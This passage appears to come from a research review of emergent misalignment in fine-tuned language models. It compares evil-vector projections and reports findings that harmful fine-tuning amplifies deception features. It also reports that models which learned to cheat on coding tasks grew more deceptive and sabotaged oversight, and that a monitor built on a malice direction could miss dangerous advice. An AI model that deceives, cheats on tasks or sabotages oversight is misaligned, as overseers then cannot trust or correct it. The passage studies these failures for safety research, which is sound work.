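Su and colleagues provide less direct evidence about evil. They found that a model fine-tuned to be evil had high projections on the evil vector when a jailbreak suited to that character succeeded, and projections near baseline when a direct harmful request failed. Only the successful jailbreaks produced harmful text, so the difference in projections may partly reflect what the model wrote.

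Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is not a general evil persona. They measured how far each test question was from the training data in the original model's activation space. If misalignment generalises from the data, more distant questions should get less evil answers. They compared models trained on insecure code with the original models under an evil system prompt. The table gives the rank correlation between distance and evil scores, averaged within groups of up to 20 questions.

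| Model | Trained on insecure code | Evil system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | +0.69 |

Prompting and fine-tuning clearly differ in three of the models, but not in Olmo. Even a clear difference is weak evidence about direction, because fine-tuning could push activations along the evil vector strongly for nearby questions and weakly for distant ones. To rule this out, Li and colleagues would have to project the fine-tuning shift onto the evil vector for each question.

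The evidence on deception is mixed. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that harmful fine-tuning of four open models amplified features related to deception and manipulation, along with sarcasm and jailbreak personas. If the feature labels are accurate, this suggests that deception is part of what changes. But Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues report that when a model learned to cheat on real coding tasks, deception and sabotage of oversight increased without broad misalignment. A model can evidently become more deceptive without moving far along a general misalignment direction.

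The evidence for sycophancy and hallucination is even weaker. In Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' paired datasets, the more harmful version of each falsehood had a higher sycophancy projection, while the hallucination projections were about equal. But these projections were measured on training data in the original model, so they can't replace the missing cosines.

### Reckless speakers and evil ones

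Nadaf's subspace does not necessarily fill the gap for evil, even though adding it to a model produces misaligned answers, because recklessness and malice are different traits. Evil, as this literature defines it, involves a wish to harm or manipulate people, while recklessness needs only indifference to risk or too much confidence. A friend who recommends scuba diving without training may mean well, and a poisoner may be extremely careful.

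The prompts combine recklessness with harm, so the subspace could overlap with an evil vector for that reason alone, just as a shared instruction to misbehave can make the vectors for two unrelated vices overlap. The subspace also has a cosine of 0.565 with the direction for the default Assistant, so it may resemble an evil vector partly because neither kind of speaker is much like the Assistant. (Removing that component did not change Nadaf's main result.)

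A judge that scores dangerous advice as misaligned will give a careless adviser and a malicious one the same score. This may be why overconfidence predicted later misalignment much better than dishonesty did when Villegas-Suarez and colleagues pooled their datasets.

Nadaf's method could separate the two traits if the model read the same text as the work of four speakers: reckless and malicious (RM), careful and malicious (CM), reckless and kind (RK), and careful and kind (CK). With $\mu$ for the mean activation under each description, the two directions would be

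$$v_{\text{reckless}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mu_{RM}-\mu_{CM})+(\mu_{RK}-\mu_{CK})\big], \qquad v_{\text{malice}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mu_{RM}-\mu_{RK})+(\mu_{CM}-\mu_{CK})\big]$$

Researchers could project the shifts from different harmful fine-tunes onto separate directions for malice and recklessness. If training on bad medical advice moved a model mainly along the recklessness direction, a monitor based on the malice direction could miss a model that gives dangerous advice without showing malice.
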